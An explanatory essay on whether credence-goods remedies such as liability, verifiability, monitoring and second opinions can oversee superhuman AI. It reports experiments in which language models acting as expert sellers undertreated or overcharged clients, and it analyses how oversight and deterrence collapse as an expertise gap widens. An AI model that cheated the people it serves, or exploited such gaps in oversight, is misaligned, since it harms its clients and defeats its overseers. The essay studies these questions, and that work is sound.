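# Whether the ways people supervise human experts carry over to superhuman AI

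## What does it mean to supervise someone who knows more than you do?

People often have to oversee work they could not do themselves. Patients question their doctors, shareholders hold managers to account, and government inspectors examine banks whose staff understand the business better than the inspectors do. Societies handle this with second opinions, malpractice suits, licences and audits, among other methods. These methods were developed for human experts, whose lead over other people is limited and who usually have rivals of similar ability. The question is whether they would also work for an AI that is better than every human at the task.

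The expertise gap is how much better the expert is at a task than the person supervising it. An overseer is a person or AI system that checks the work of a more capable party.

### A patient and a doctor

Suppose a surgeon examines a patient's painful knee, recommends an operation and performs it. Economists call the patient the principal, who delegates a task, and the surgeon the agent, who does the task and knows more about it. In *The Economics of Agency*, Arrow (1984) treats physician and patient as a notorious case of this relationship. He argues that it rests entirely on the doctor's superior knowledge, which also prevents the patient from checking how diligent the doctor has been.

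Luck makes this worse. Some knees heal badly after excellent surgery and others recover on their own, so the result is only weak evidence of how careful the surgeon was. Arrow also separates hidden action (how carefully the surgeon operated) from hidden information (what the surgeon saw on the scan). A patient who lacks that information could watch the whole operation and still not know whether operating was the right choice.

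Knee surgery is a credence good, a service whose buyer cannot judge, even after receiving it, whether it was needed or how good it was. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the category in 1973. After the operation the patient knows that the pain has gone, but not whether six weeks of exercises would have worked as well. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) sorts what can go wrong into undertreatment (less than the buyer needs), overtreatment (more than the buyer needs) and overcharging (a bill for more than the expert delivered).

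Dulleck and Kerschbamer begin with the folk advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk of the car. The old part shows that the mechanic replaced something. Economists call this verifiability, meaning that the client can see which service the expert delivered. It protects against overcharging, but only a customer who can recognise that the old part was sound learns anything about overtreatment. Whether a service is a credence good therefore depends on who is buying it, and they point out that a patient with a medical education may have no credence-good problem at all.

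This gap in knowledge can also cost the principal money. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) describes agency rent as what an agent earns beyond the cost of its work because the principal cannot see everything it knows and does. Suppose the operation costs the surgeon $8,000, counting staff, materials and what the surgeon could have earned elsewhere in that time. If the patient, unable to judge any of this, pays $10,000, the rent is $2,000. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020) lists what determines the size of such rents: the agent's private information, the nature of the task, how well the principal can estimate the value of the work, and how much agents compete. The principal's loss can be much larger than the agent's rent. An unnecessary operation might earn the surgeon a few hundred dollars and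 leave the patient with months of recovery.

Even a perfectly honest doctor needs supervision, because everyone makes mistakes. Yondon Fu's *Supervising unreliable experts* calls every worker with special knowledge an unreliable expert for this reason. Fu observes that organisations already catch such mistakes through peer review, reporting lines and retrospectives, even where the supervisor knows less than the worker. An overseer therefore has two jobs, catching errors and removing the incentive for self-serving choices, and a remedy may work well for one and poorly for the other.

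### What each remedy requires someone to see

*The Greedy Doctor Problem*, by Jan Hendrik Kirchner, is a thought experiment about an overseer who can observe almost nothing. A rich patient with no medical knowledge hires a doctor who cares only about money. The patient never learns whether the diagnosis is right, so the fee can depend only on what the doctor says. A doctor paid for each disease will report diseases, one paid for good news will always report good news, and one paid a flat fee has no reason to examine the patient. If the patient hires two such doctors and pays them only when they agree, they will settle on one answer and keep repeating it.

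Real patients are in a better position than this, since most of them eventually notice whether they recover. But the extreme case shows that supervision requires someone to observe something other than what the expert says. The main remedies differ in who that observer is.

- A better informed client must be able to observe enough of the problem and of the work to tell necessary treatment from unnecessary treatment.
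- For a second opinion, an outside expert (someone about as able as the first expert, and independent of that expert) must be able to examine the same case, and the client must be able to see whether the two agree.
- Under liability, the expert's duty to make good or pay if the client's problem is not solved, a court must be able to observe that the problem remains and, where the law requires fault, what the expert did.
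- In outcome review, which means judging an expert by results afterwards without judging the work itself, the reviewer must be able to observe results that are clear enough and numerous enough to separate skill from luck.
- An outside regulator must be able to observe the expert's methods and records, and must understand them well enough to judge them for the client.

Even in medicine these conditions are hard to meet. Arrow remarks that malpractice liability does not cover ordinary shirking and requires very special kinds of evidence. When a second opinion contradicts the first, the client has to decide which expert to believe, and Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can do that. Agreement can also mislead, because two doctors who learned from the same mistaken textbook will confirm each other's mistake. This is a shared error, which several experts or AI systems make because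 their training was alike.

Supervisors can't easily buy the knowledge they lack, either. In a 1963 article on medical care, Arrow observed that a buyer who knew enough to measure the value of a piece of information would already have the information. He argued that institutions outside the market develop to address this problem. His examples included the licensing of physicians, which is a form of outside regulation, and the expectation that a doctor will put the patient's welfare first. That expectation is a form of trust, which patients rely on when they can't judge the doctor's conduct by observation.

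### Three kinds of gap

"Knows more" can mean several things, and the remedies do not cope equally well with all of them.

The simplest kind of knowledge gap is a gap in facts, as when a surgeon has seen a scan that the patient has not. Arrow calls this hidden information. Disclosure closes the gap, at least for a patient who can read a scan.

A gap in reasoning remains even after an expert shares all the facts. In Kirchner's greedy doctor case, doctor and patient have access to the same facts and differ only in how much they can compute from them. The patient has the scan, the blood tests and every medical journal, but still cannot work out what they imply. This is called logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Kirchner connects it with Vinge's principle, which holds that in a domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent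 agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Anyone who could predict the moves could also make them, and would then be just as capable. The less intelligent agent may still be able to predict the result. For example, a casual chess player doesn't know what a grandmaster will play next but can be fairly sure who will win. An expert can also narrow a gap in reasoning by laying out the steps, because checking a step often takes less skill than finding it.

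A gap in ideas is harder to close, because the expert uses concepts that the overseer could not follow even with an explanation. Some evidence comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) name three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that humans do not yet have. They searched the internal workings of AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself, for concepts that carried information missing from human games. They turned these concepts into puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters. In one position, most players would capture a pawn or piece with the rook on the kingside, while AlphaZero moves its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. After studying AlphaZero's choices in such positions, the grandmasters found moves of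 this kind more often than before.

So people could learn at least some ideas that go beyond human chess knowledge. It is harder to say how many they could not learn, because Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that they could first teach to another AI system, which would have excluded any concept too strange to teach. The people they taught were also among the best players alive. A good club player may be unable to learn an idea that a former world champion can, so whether a gap is one of reasoning or of ideas depends partly on who the overseer is and how long they have to learn.

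Chess is also an easier case, since there is usually a way to find out whether a move was good. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises the same worry about research by AI systems, whose results might rest on novel mathematics that people struggle to understand and whose errors might be harder to notice. An overseer who cannot follow the ideas can still look at the results or rely on a go-between who does follow them.

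### Gradual decline and abrupt failure

As the knowledge gap widens, a remedy can gradually protect the overseer less, or it can keep working until the gap reaches a certain size and then abruptly lose most of its effect.

An invented example shows both. Suppose the overseer notices 55 per cent of a surgeon's faults when the gap is small, and that figure falls by ten percentage points each time the gap widens. One surgeon is honest but makes mistakes. Another is calculating, gains $1,000 from every unnecessary operation, and pays a $5,000 penalty whenever the overseer notices one. The calculating surgeon will operate needlessly only if the gain exceeds the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by $5,000.

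| Width of gap | Chance that the overseer notices a fault | Honest surgeon: mistakes missed, out of 100 | Calculating surgeon: expected penalty | Calculating surgeon: operates needlessly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45 | $2,750 | No |
| 2 | 45% | 55 | $2,250 | No |
| 3 | 35% | 65 | $1,750 | No |
| 4 | 25% | 75 | $1,250 | No |
| 5 | 15% | 85 | $750 | Yes, whenever possible |

The chance that the overseer detects a problem falls at the same steady rate in both cases. Harm from the honest surgeon grows steadily too, but the calculating surgeon is deterred for the first four steps. Deterrence then collapses at the fifth, because the chance of detection has fallen below 20 per cent, the point at which penalty and gain balance. An overseer who had watched only the first four steps would have seen no sign that this was about to happen. Evidence from narrow gaps is therefore hard to interpret,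 because a remedy that shows no sign of weakening may be robust or may be close to its limit.

Supervision can fail abruptly for reasons other than incentives. A second opinion can be useful as long as one sufficiently able outside expert exists, and can lose most of its value when the AI surpasses the last such expert.

### Why the question is live

As of December 2026, AI systems have exceeded the best humans at chess for decades and now do so in parts of mathematics, where they proved long-open conjectures this year. In much other work, a competent person can still check what a system has done, but such checks are getting harder to arrange. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes systems that plan and carry out complex tasks with only limited human involvement. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that people find it harder to intervene reliably as automated systems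 become more capable, partly because overseeing them erodes the skills that oversight requires. If an AI system surpassed every human, its clients would have no outside human expert to consult. It could work far faster than any reviewer reads and run as many copies with the same training and therefore the same blind spots.

People disagree about whether the remedies will keep working with superhuman AI. Hanson expects them to, because agents have always known more than their principals, and he thinks losses should grow roughly in step with the value of what the agents do. Others expect the remedies to work only while people can still see enough to correct their agents. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, for example, fears that human control will weaken until society can no longer recover from a failure of many automated systems at once.

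## When can a client rely on an expert whose work the client cannot judge?

Economists have worked out when even a selfish expert will treat an ignorant client honestly. The client doesn't have to understand the work, but someone on the client's side must be able to tell either what the expert did or whether the problem remains.

Research on this began with Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), which studied how market conditions affect the amount of cheating. A garage gains by doing unnecessary repairs when its mechanics are idle, and by billing for repairs it never did when it has a long queue. Later economists reached seemingly contradictory results. Dulleck and Kerschbamer traced many of these contradictions to unstated assumptions about what clients can see, and built a single model in which they could drop those assumptions one at a time.

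### A client who can see almost nothing

Suppose a car will not start, and it is equally likely to have a minor fault or a major one. A minor repair costs the garage 2 and fixes only the minor fault. A major repair costs the garage 6 and fixes either fault. A working car is worth 10 to the owner.

| | Car needed the minor repair | Car needed the major repair |
|---|---|---|
| Garage does the minor repair | Car works | Car does not work |
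| Garage does the major repair | Car works | Car works |

The car works in three of the four cases, and the owner cannot tell those three apart. The owner can detect only undertreatment, because the car still doesn't work. When the car does work, the owner may have paid for an engine it did not need (overtreatment) or one the garage never fitted (overcharging).

If nothing restrains the garage, it profits most by always doing the minor repair and charging for the major one. Half the cars still will not start, so a visit is worth only 5 to the owner on average. Suppose the owner could gain 1.6 by taking the bus instead. If prices are whole numbers, an owner who foresees the cheating will pay at most 3. At that price the garage earns 1 per car and the owner gains 2, for a total of 3. Honest repairs would produce a total gain of 6, twice as much, because a working car is worth 10 and the right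 repair costs 4 on average.

### Equal profit on every treatment

Now suppose the owner can see which repair the garage did, a condition called verifiability. The garage can no longer bill for an engine it did not fit, but it can still fit an engine the car did not need, or do a minor repair on a car that needed a major one. Its choice depends on the prices it has posted. In the table, the price of the minor repair stays at 3 while the price of the major one varies.

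| Price of major repair | Profit on minor repair | Profit on major repair | What a selfish garage does | Owner's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | −1 | Always the minor repair | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | Always the minor repair | 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | Whichever the car needs | 5 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | Always the major repair | 2 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | Always the major repair | 1 |

At prices of 3 and 7 the garage earns 1 whatever it does, so it gains nothing by lying. The owner pays 5 on average and always gets a working car. Economists call these equal-markup prices. Garages have a reason to post them, because an owner can compare the two profits and avoid garages that have a reason to cheat. Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest that garages that charge one hourly rate for every job may be doing something similar.

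The owner doesn't need to know anything about engines, but does need to know that the repairs cost 2 and 6. Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede that this is a very strong assumption. They also assume that an expert who earns the same either way will choose to be honest. The table shows that the owner loses more than half the gain if the price of the major repair is off by just 1 in either direction.

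### One price and a guarantee

Now suppose the garage is liable for getting the car running, but the owner cannot see which repair it did. The garage will always claim to have done the major repair, so the owner considers only the higher price, say 5. At that price, the garage earns 3 on each minor fault and loses 1 on each major fault, for an average profit of 1. It has no reason to fit an unnecessary engine, which would cost it 4 more and bring in no extra revenue. The owner gets a working car for 5 and is as well off on average as with equal markups. The garage still lies about which repair it did, but the owner pays no more than the price already accepted.

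The loss on major faults makes the garage vulnerable to a rival that offers only minor repairs, at a price of 3. The rival could draw away the owners whose faults turn out to be minor, and the first garage would be left with the expensive cases and have to raise its price. Dulleck and Kerschbamer therefore assume that a client who has received a diagnosis stays with the same expert for the treatment. They also assume that clients are alike. If clients differ, an expert without rivals may diagnose some honestly and sell the rest the major treatment without a serious diagnosis.

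Combining liability with verifiability leaves the client more room for error than verifiability alone. If a garage must fix the car and the owner can see which repairs it makes, the garage behaves honestly whenever it profits at least as much from the minor repair as from the major one. This condition holds in the first three rows of the table, so the owner can be somewhat wrong about the garage's costs and still be treated honestly.

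All of this concerns experts' temptation to cheat, not their honest mistakes. The experts in the model always diagnose correctly, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer deliberately leave out differences in skill and effort.

### A test with 936 students

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested the theory in a laboratory with the costs and values used above. In the experiment, 936 students played for real money over 16 rounds, in groups of four experts and four clients. Experts posted prices, clients decided whether to buy, and experts then learned what each client needed and chose a treatment and a bill. A player who did not trade received 1.6. The researchers switched four conditions on and off: liability, verifiability, clients' ability to recognise an expert from earlier rounds, and their ability to choose among competing experts.

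In the simplest version, the computer paired each client with one expert at random, and clients could not recognise experts they had met before. Efficiency in the table is the share of possible gains from trade that the players achieved.

| Rule | Clients who bought | Efficiency | Serious problems undertreated | Average income per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 18% | 53% | 1.00 |
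| Verifiability only | 50% | 16% | 60% | 1.06 |
| Liability only | 82% | 84% | Impossible | 2.12 |
| Both | 82% | 81% | Impossible | 2.37 |

The theory had predicted full efficiency with either rule, but only liability came close, and verifiability did not improve efficiency at all. Dulleck and colleagues withdrew the advice, which two of them had given in 2006, to ask the mechanic for the old part.

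Part of the problem was that experts posted equal-markup prices only about 4 per cent of the time. They most often charged 6 for the minor treatment and 8 for the major one, which looks fair because it would split the gains equally if the expert were honest. But at these prices the expert earns 4 on the minor treatment and only 2 on the major one, and so has an incentive to undertreat.

When experts did post equal markups, they still overtreated 40 per cent of the clients with minor problems. They usually charged 4 for the minor treatment and 8 for the major one, which earned them 2 either way. A client with a minor problem gains 6 from the minor treatment but only 2 from the major one, so an expert who dislikes earning less than the client can overtreat to make their gains equal, at no cost. Dulleck and colleagues think this explains much of the failure. Equal markups give the expert no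 financial reason either to cheat or to be honest, so any small motive can decide what the expert does.

Verifiability helped when clients could choose among competing experts. Efficiency was then 34 per cent with verifiability and 13 per cent with neither verifiability nor liability. When clients could also recognise experts from earlier rounds, the figures were 46 and 14 per cent. With liability and competition, efficiency reached 92 per cent.

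The experiment shows what liability would achieve if it were perfectly enforced, because the software prevented experts from undertreating and no student had to prove anything to a court. Dulleck and colleagues point out that real liability requires someone to establish that the treatment failed, and ask how a patient could prove that they are in pain. They add that real experts, unlike those in the laboratory, sometimes misdiagnose, and that an expert who fears a lawsuit may overtreat to be safe.

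About a quarter of the experts gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds even when there was neither liability nor verifiability and cheating would have earned them more.

### Language models as the expert

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, put a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), in the expert's place, with the same costs and values as before. When copies of the model played both experts and clients, every client approached an expert if liability applied, and none did otherwise. Among human clients, with neither rule in force, 66 per cent approached human experts and between 44 and 50 per cent approached AI ones, a difference that disappeared under liability.

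Equal markups did not keep the AI honest. Erlei told it to maximise the expert's income and, in one version, showed it 300 decisions by earlier human clients. Under verifiability it then posted prices of 4 and 8, which should have reassured clients because it earned the same markup on either treatment. Two thirds of the clients approached it, about as many as approached human experts. It gave them all the minor treatment, whatever they needed, although it earned nothing extra by doing so. This violated the theory's assumption that an expert with no reason to lie will tell the truth.

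The owner of a language model can write down its objective and show it to clients, which is not possible with a human expert. Erlei tested this by letting human experts hand their decisions to the AI. In some markets the AI's objective was always to maximise the expert's income. In others the expert could choose among several objectives, including the combined income of expert and client, or fairness between them. About 600 human clients then decided whether to buy, and only some of them could see the objectives. The table gives the results with neither liability nor verifiability. Efficiency here is the players' total income as a share of the maximum, so the figures are not comparable with those from 2011.

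| AI's objective | Could clients see it? | Clients who approached an expert | Efficiency | Income per client | Income per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the expert's income | No | 70% | 51% | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Always the expert's income | Yes | 56% | 52% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Chosen by the expert | No | 66% | 52% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Chosen by the expert | Yes | 80% | 74% | 2.9 | 1.5 |

Disclosure helped most where experts had a choice, because clients could then reward the better objectives. The share of clients who went to an AI that served only the expert fell from 53 to 11 per cent, and the share who went to one that maximised combined income rose from 20 to 58 per cent. But experts earned the most when the AI served only them and its objective was hidden. They therefore had little reason to disclose the objective voluntarily, so disclosure would have to be compulsory.

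The disclosed objective would also have to be true. In this experiment, clients saw the actual instruction the AI had received, and nobody could fake it. Even a true objective can mislead a client who does not work out what follows from it. In Erlei's simulations, an AI told to care only about fairness still undertreated about half the serious problems under verifiability. An AI told to maximise combined income overcharged 92 per cent of the time under liability. This is consistent with its instructions, because overcharging only moves money from one player to the other.

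Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, repeated the simulations with GPT-5.1, from November 2025, and added markets that lasted 16 rounds. Fraud was nearly total or nearly absent, depending on the experts' objective. In the 16-round markets with verifiability and no way to recognise experts, AI experts with a self-interested objective undertreated 97 per cent of serious problems, and those with no stated objective undertreated all of them. Experts told to be fair or to maximise combined income undertreated 3 per cent or less. Human experts in the corresponding part of the 2011 experiment undertreated 53 per cent. A human market includes both honest and dishonest people, which limits how bad or how good it can get, whereas experts that are copies of one model with the same instruction all turn honest or dishonest together.

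The AI clients were poor overseers because they looked at how high the prices were and ignored the incentives those prices gave the expert. In the single-round markets with verifiability, all of them bought from experts whose average prices were 4 and 7, which reward undertreatment, and none bought at 5 and 9, where the markups are equal. The experts cheated at both sets of prices. Verifiability gave no reliable benefit, while liability again brought every client into the market. Newer models may price and choose more shrewdly, but a shrewder client would still need experts who are honest when cheating earns them nothing extra.

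### How wide a gap each rule can tolerate

None of these derivations depends on the size of the expertise gap. At prices of 3 and 7, an owner who has never looked under the bonnet is as safe as one who could almost do the repair. The theory does require the client to be able to recognise something, but the client can still have that ability when the expert is vastly better at the work.

Verifiability requires that the client can tell which service the expert delivered. This can be easy even when the service is difficult to perform. Records can help a client who was not present. Restorers of historic cars, for example, photograph each step, but the photographs help only clients who understand what they show. Clients must also be able to estimate the expert's costs, a separate skill that they may lose before they lose the ability to identify the service.

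Liability works only if the client or a court can tell when the problem is still there. Anyone can tell when a car will not start, but *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (Emons, 1997) gives examples of results that mislead. New brake shoes work equally well whether or not the old ones were faulty. A wisdom tooth that was sound at the last check-up may later start to hurt, so the pain does not prove that the dentist neglected it.

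An invented example shows how recognition might fail with a superhuman expert. A company pays an AI firm a flat fee to secure its software. A quick scan costs the firm 2 and removes simple flaws, while a full audit costs 6 and also removes deep ones. Half of all clients have a deep flaw. No one at the company could perform the audit or distinguish it from a scan with a longer report, so verifiability fails. Liability still holds as long as the company eventually discovers any flaw that remains.

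Suppose the firm must perform the audit at its own expense whenever a client discovers a deep flaw that it missed. For a client with a deep flaw, the firm can spend 6 on an audit now, or spend 2 on a scan and another 6 if the client discovers the flaw. If clients discover seven in ten of the missed flaws, the scan costs the firm 6.2 on average, so the audit is cheaper. If they discover six in ten, the scan costs 5.6 and the firm switches to scans. The switch happens when the discovery rate falls below two thirds. Every client ends up secure above that rate, but just below it about one client in six is left with a flaw that nobody knows about, and that share rises steadily to one in two as discoveries become rarer. A fine of 10 for each discovered flaw, on top of the audit, would lower the threshold to one in four. Higher penalties can therefore make up for clients discovering fewer flaws,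 but not for clients discovering none.

Inspectors might check an expert's work for a client who cannot judge it at all. Hu and Lei (2023), in *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets*, model an expert whom an inspector monitors only some of the time. The expert has to report the diagnosis truthfully when monitored but can report anything otherwise, and the client cannot tell which case applies.

Suppose that 30 clients in 100 have a serious problem and need the major treatment, which earns the expert more. Clients find its higher price worth paying only if they are at least 50 per cent sure they need it. The expert recommends it to everyone when unmonitored, but only to those who need it when monitored. If monitoring covers 60 per cent of cases, the expert recommends it to the 30 clients who need it and 28 who do not. Just over half of them need it, so the recommendation is worth following.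 If monitoring covers 55 per cent, the expert recommends it to the same 30 and about 32 others. Fewer than half now need it, so clients do better to ignore the recommendation. Economists call this a collapse of trust, because a slight drop in monitoring has made the recommendation worthless.

The collapse depends on fixed prices. An expert who is free to cut the price of the major treatment can keep clients following the advice as monitoring weakens, because they will buy a cheaper treatment on weaker evidence. But Hu and Lei also find that once monitoring is frequent enough to make such an expert's advice credible, more monitoring raises the expert's income and leaves clients no better off than if they had never consulted the expert. Their results suggest that regulating prices protects clients better than monitoring experts more closely.

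If clients can tell neither which service they received nor whether their problem was solved, the selfish expert goes back to giving everyone the minor treatment and charging for the major one. Clients can only refuse to buy, and they do this badly. In the simplest version of the 2011 experiment, where clients could neither choose among experts nor recognise them, clients without liability earned an average of 1.00 or 1.06 per round, but could have earned 1.6 by staying out. They did learn, but slowly. After a treatment that worked, 57 per cent bought again in the next round, compared with 32 per cent after undertreatment. The AI clients that Erlei and Meub studied did worse in one of the 16-round markets, where they could recognise individual experts and the experts served only themselves. Each group of four clients earned 55 in total and would have earned 102 by never buying. All these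 clients could learn from their gains and losses, which they saw after every round, but a client who cannot tell whether the treatment worked lacks even that information.

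## Do experts exploit clients more when clients know less?

Experts generally do exploit clients more when clients know less. Obstetricians, taxi drivers and computer repairers have all given more expensive or worse service to clients who seemed to know less. But knowing a bit more helps less than one might expect. The clearest benefits go to people who know nearly as much as the expert, and in one experiment, clients who offered a half-informed guess paid more than clients who offered no guess.

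Researchers have studied this in two ways. Some compare ordinary clients with clients who are experts themselves. These comparisons cover real, high-stakes decisions, but experts differ from other people in more than knowledge. Other researchers send undercover clients who follow a script and pretend to know more or less than they do. The script removes the other differences, but researchers can't use this method to study some high-stakes decisions, such as those made during childbirth.

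### When the patient is a doctor

An American obstetrician who charges for each service typically earns about $400 to $500 more for a caesarean than for a vaginal birth, although the operation usually takes less time. A woman in labour has little chance of finding out whether she needs a caesarean, because she has only hours and can't get an independent second opinion. Johnson and Rehavi (2016) asked in *Physicians Treating Physicians* whether mothers who were doctors had fewer caesareans than other mothers.

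One study matched Californian birth records from 1996 to 2005 with the state's register of licensed doctors. Its main sample contained 582,528 first births in families where at least one parent had a degree, and 3,286 of the mothers were doctors. In hospitals where caesareans paid more, mothers who were doctors had about 7 per cent fewer caesareans than similar mothers who were not, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. Both groups had planned caesareans equally often, so the whole difference came from operations that began after labour had started, when medical guidelines are vaguest and the decision depends most on the obstetrician's judgement. Differences in which hospital or obstetrician the mothers who were doctors chose explained only about a fifth of the gap.

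About 15 per cent of Californian births took place in hospitals with the opposite incentive. These hospitals belonged to a health maintenance organisation (HMO), an insurer that also provides care. The HMO paid nearly all its doctors a salary and gave extra money to medical groups that stayed under budget, so a caesarean cost the hospital money and earned the obstetrician nothing extra. The table shows the share of births by caesarean before adjusting for differences between the mothers.

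| Type of hospital | Mothers who were doctors | Other mothers |
|---|---|---|
| Caesareans pay more | 27.4% | 29.1% |
| HMO-owned, caesareans cost money | 31.0% | 26.1% |

After adjusting for age, medical risks and other differences, Johnson and Rehavi found that mothers who weren't doctors had a C-section rate 4.9 percentage points lower in the HMO's hospitals than elsewhere, while mothers who were doctors had about the same rate in both. Only 520 doctors gave birth in the HMO's hospitals, so the study could have missed a modest effect of the financial incentive on them.

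Saving money also harmed patients. Ordinary mothers in the HMO's hospitals had fewer operations but more serious tears and more haemorrhages. Doctors who gave birth there did not have the extra haemorrhages. In the other hospitals, mothers who were doctors had fewer tears and infections than ordinary mothers, and their babies did at least as well, so these doctors evidently did not avoid surgery by taking greater risks.

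The kind of medical knowledge mattered too. In Texas, Johnson and Rehavi knew the specialties of most doctors who gave birth. Doctors in relevant fields, such as obstetrics, paediatrics, surgery and anaesthesia, had a caesarean rate 4.1 percentage points below that of other educated mothers. The rate was only 1.1 points lower for doctors in less relevant fields and about 1 point lower for nurses.

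Doctors might have fewer caesareans for reasons other than their knowledge. A dislike of surgery seems unlikely to be the reason, since they had more epidurals and more induced labours than other mothers. Losing income during a long recovery also seems unlikely, since self-employed women, who lose income when they stop working too, did not have fewer caesareans. Obstetricians might worry less that a colleague will sue, but it is hard to see why that worry would depend on the colleague's specialty. Johnson and Rehavi could not entirely rule out that obstetricians take more trouble over other doctors out of professional courtesy.

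*Is Great Information Good Enough?* (Frakes, Gruber and Jena, 2021) reached the gloomier conclusion, from ten years of US Military Health System records, that doctors do little better as patients than other people. According to a 2019 report in the medical journal CMAJ, 29 per cent of the doctors who gave birth had caesareans, compared with 31 per cent of other mothers. Before low-risk surgery, 35 per cent of both groups had tests that do little good, such as a chest X-ray before an eye operation. Doctors were no more likely than other patients to follow guidelines on diabetes or to take statins for heart disease.

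On caesareans, however, the two studies found similar effects. A fall from 31 to 29 per cent is a relative reduction of 6 or 7 per cent, about what Johnson and Rehavi found in California. Both groups' rates are far above the World Health Organization's guideline, which CMAJ gives as 10 to 15 per cent of births, so the difference between them looks small by comparison.

The studies differ more in what else they measured. Taking statins and managing diabetes depend largely on the patient's own habits, and no expert profits when a patient forgets a pill. A needless X-ray benefits whoever bills for it, but it costs an insured patient little, so the patient has little reason to object. Doctors employed by the armed forces are also salaried, so they have less reason to order one. The military records therefore mostly test whether knowledge leads people to make good choices, rather than whether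 it protects them against an expert who stands to gain.

Needless tests may also persist because doctors learn to regard them as routine, and still do when they are patients themselves. Johnson and Rehavi similarly suspect that hospital policies and standards of care drove up the caesarean rate, which rose from 20 to 32 per cent over the years they studied. That rise is too large for changes in patients' knowledge or doctors' pay to explain. Even a patient who is a doctor can depart only so far from normal practice. An informed client can therefore catch an expert who departs from the profession's standards for profit, but has much less protection when the standards themselves are wrong.

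### Passengers who do not know the way

A doctor may perform an unnecessary caesarean out of greed or honest caution, and we can't tell which from hospital records. Taxi rides are easier to interpret, because a driver who takes a long detour in his own city is unlikely to be confused or being cautious. *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), by the economist Loukas Balafoutas and three colleagues, reports a field experiment with taxis in Athens. Drivers there keep any extra money they make in a shift and spend long periods queuing for passengers, so prolonging a ride usually earns them more than finishing it quickly.

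Three undercover passengers took taxis from the same rank to the same destination, a minute or two apart, each carrying a hidden GPS device that recorded the route. One only named the destination, in Greek. Another also spoke Greek, but asked whether the driver knew the place and said he did not know the city. The third said the same in English, which suggested that he did not know the Greek fare rules either. Balafoutas reports these results for 348 rides.

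| What the passenger seemed not to know | Detours | Rides with an inflated fare |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Hardly any | About 5% |
| The route | About twice as long | About 5% |
| The route and the fare rules | About twice as long | About 20% |

Most taxi drivers were honest with every passenger, but some exploited what passengers did not know. They took longer routes with passengers who did not know the city, and added false surcharges if those passengers also seemed not to know the fares.

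The experiment also shows that a small sample can mislead. In an earlier version with 174 rides, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011) reported that drivers cheated more when the passenger wore a suit and carried a briefcase. With twice as many rides, they found no clear effect of apparent income.

In *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market* (2013), Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter returned to Athens to study passengers who had little reason to care about the price. All the passengers said they were not from Athens and asked for a receipt, and half added that their employer would reimburse them. In the final sample of 400 rides, drivers overcharged 37 per cent of the passengers who mentioned an employer and 20 per cent of the others (Balafoutas, *Taking uninformed consumers for a ride*, LSE Business Review, 2017). Mentioning an employer raised the average fare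 by 6.7 per cent.

Passengers who mentioned an employer seemed to know as little as those who did not, so the drivers were responding to how likely the passenger was to object. Mentioning an employer did not lead to longer detours. Balafoutas and colleagues suggest that this is because employees do not mind a higher bill but do mind losing time, and because drivers can add a false surcharge without using fuel. In an earlier sample of 256 rides, the share of men overcharged rose from 14 to 37.5 per cent when they mentioned an employer. The remark made little difference for women, whom drivers already overcharged on nearly a third of rides.

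The ability to spot a false charge, then, protects a client only if the expert expects the client to use it. Companies and insurers are in a weak position because they pay for services that someone else receives and may never hear what happened.

### Clients who know a little

Balafoutas concluded from the taxi experiment that customers should avoid seeming clueless. He suggested using a few technical terms at the garage, or pretending to have a doctor in the family. Two of his co-authors later ran an experiment that casts doubt on part of this advice.

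For *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (2023), Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter bought 12 identical refurbished laptops and loosened the memory modules, so that the machines beeped and would not start. A repairer can fix this without new parts by pushing the modules back in. A website that interprets the beeps lists faulty memory as the most likely cause and a faulty main board as the second most likely. The researchers wrote to 119 repair shops in five German cities and varied what the customer said. Helpers who did not know the experiment's purpose then dropped off the laptops.

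| What the customer wrote | Average price |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the cause or the price | €38 |
| "I think it's the memory" (correct) | €45 |
| Go ahead if it costs less than €50 | €47 |
| "I think it's the main board" (wrong) | €85, or €67 without one bill of €450 |
| Go ahead if it costs less than €200 | €87 |

The quotations in the table are paraphrases. There was no sign that a correct guess saves money, though the experiment was too small to detect a slight saving, and the differences among the top three prices may be due to chance. A wrong guess or a high price limit clearly cost the customer more.

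Shops claimed unnecessary extra work in 22 per cent of cases after a wrong guess or a high limit, and in 7 per cent of the others. The extra work was also more expensive in the first group, averaging €174 compared with €74. Kerschbamer and colleagues had expected a difference like this, since a customer who already fears a broken main board is less likely to protest at a large bill. A wrong guess did not make the work harder. When the researchers later surveyed 30 repair shops, 28 called the fault easy or very easy to diagnose and 26 said a wrong guess would add little or no time.

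A customer who relies on the website cannot tell whether the guess is right. If it is right half the time, customers who share it pay about €56 on average, even leaving out the €450 bill, compared with €38 for those who say nothing. Even a customer who was certain the guess was right would have had no reason to mention it.

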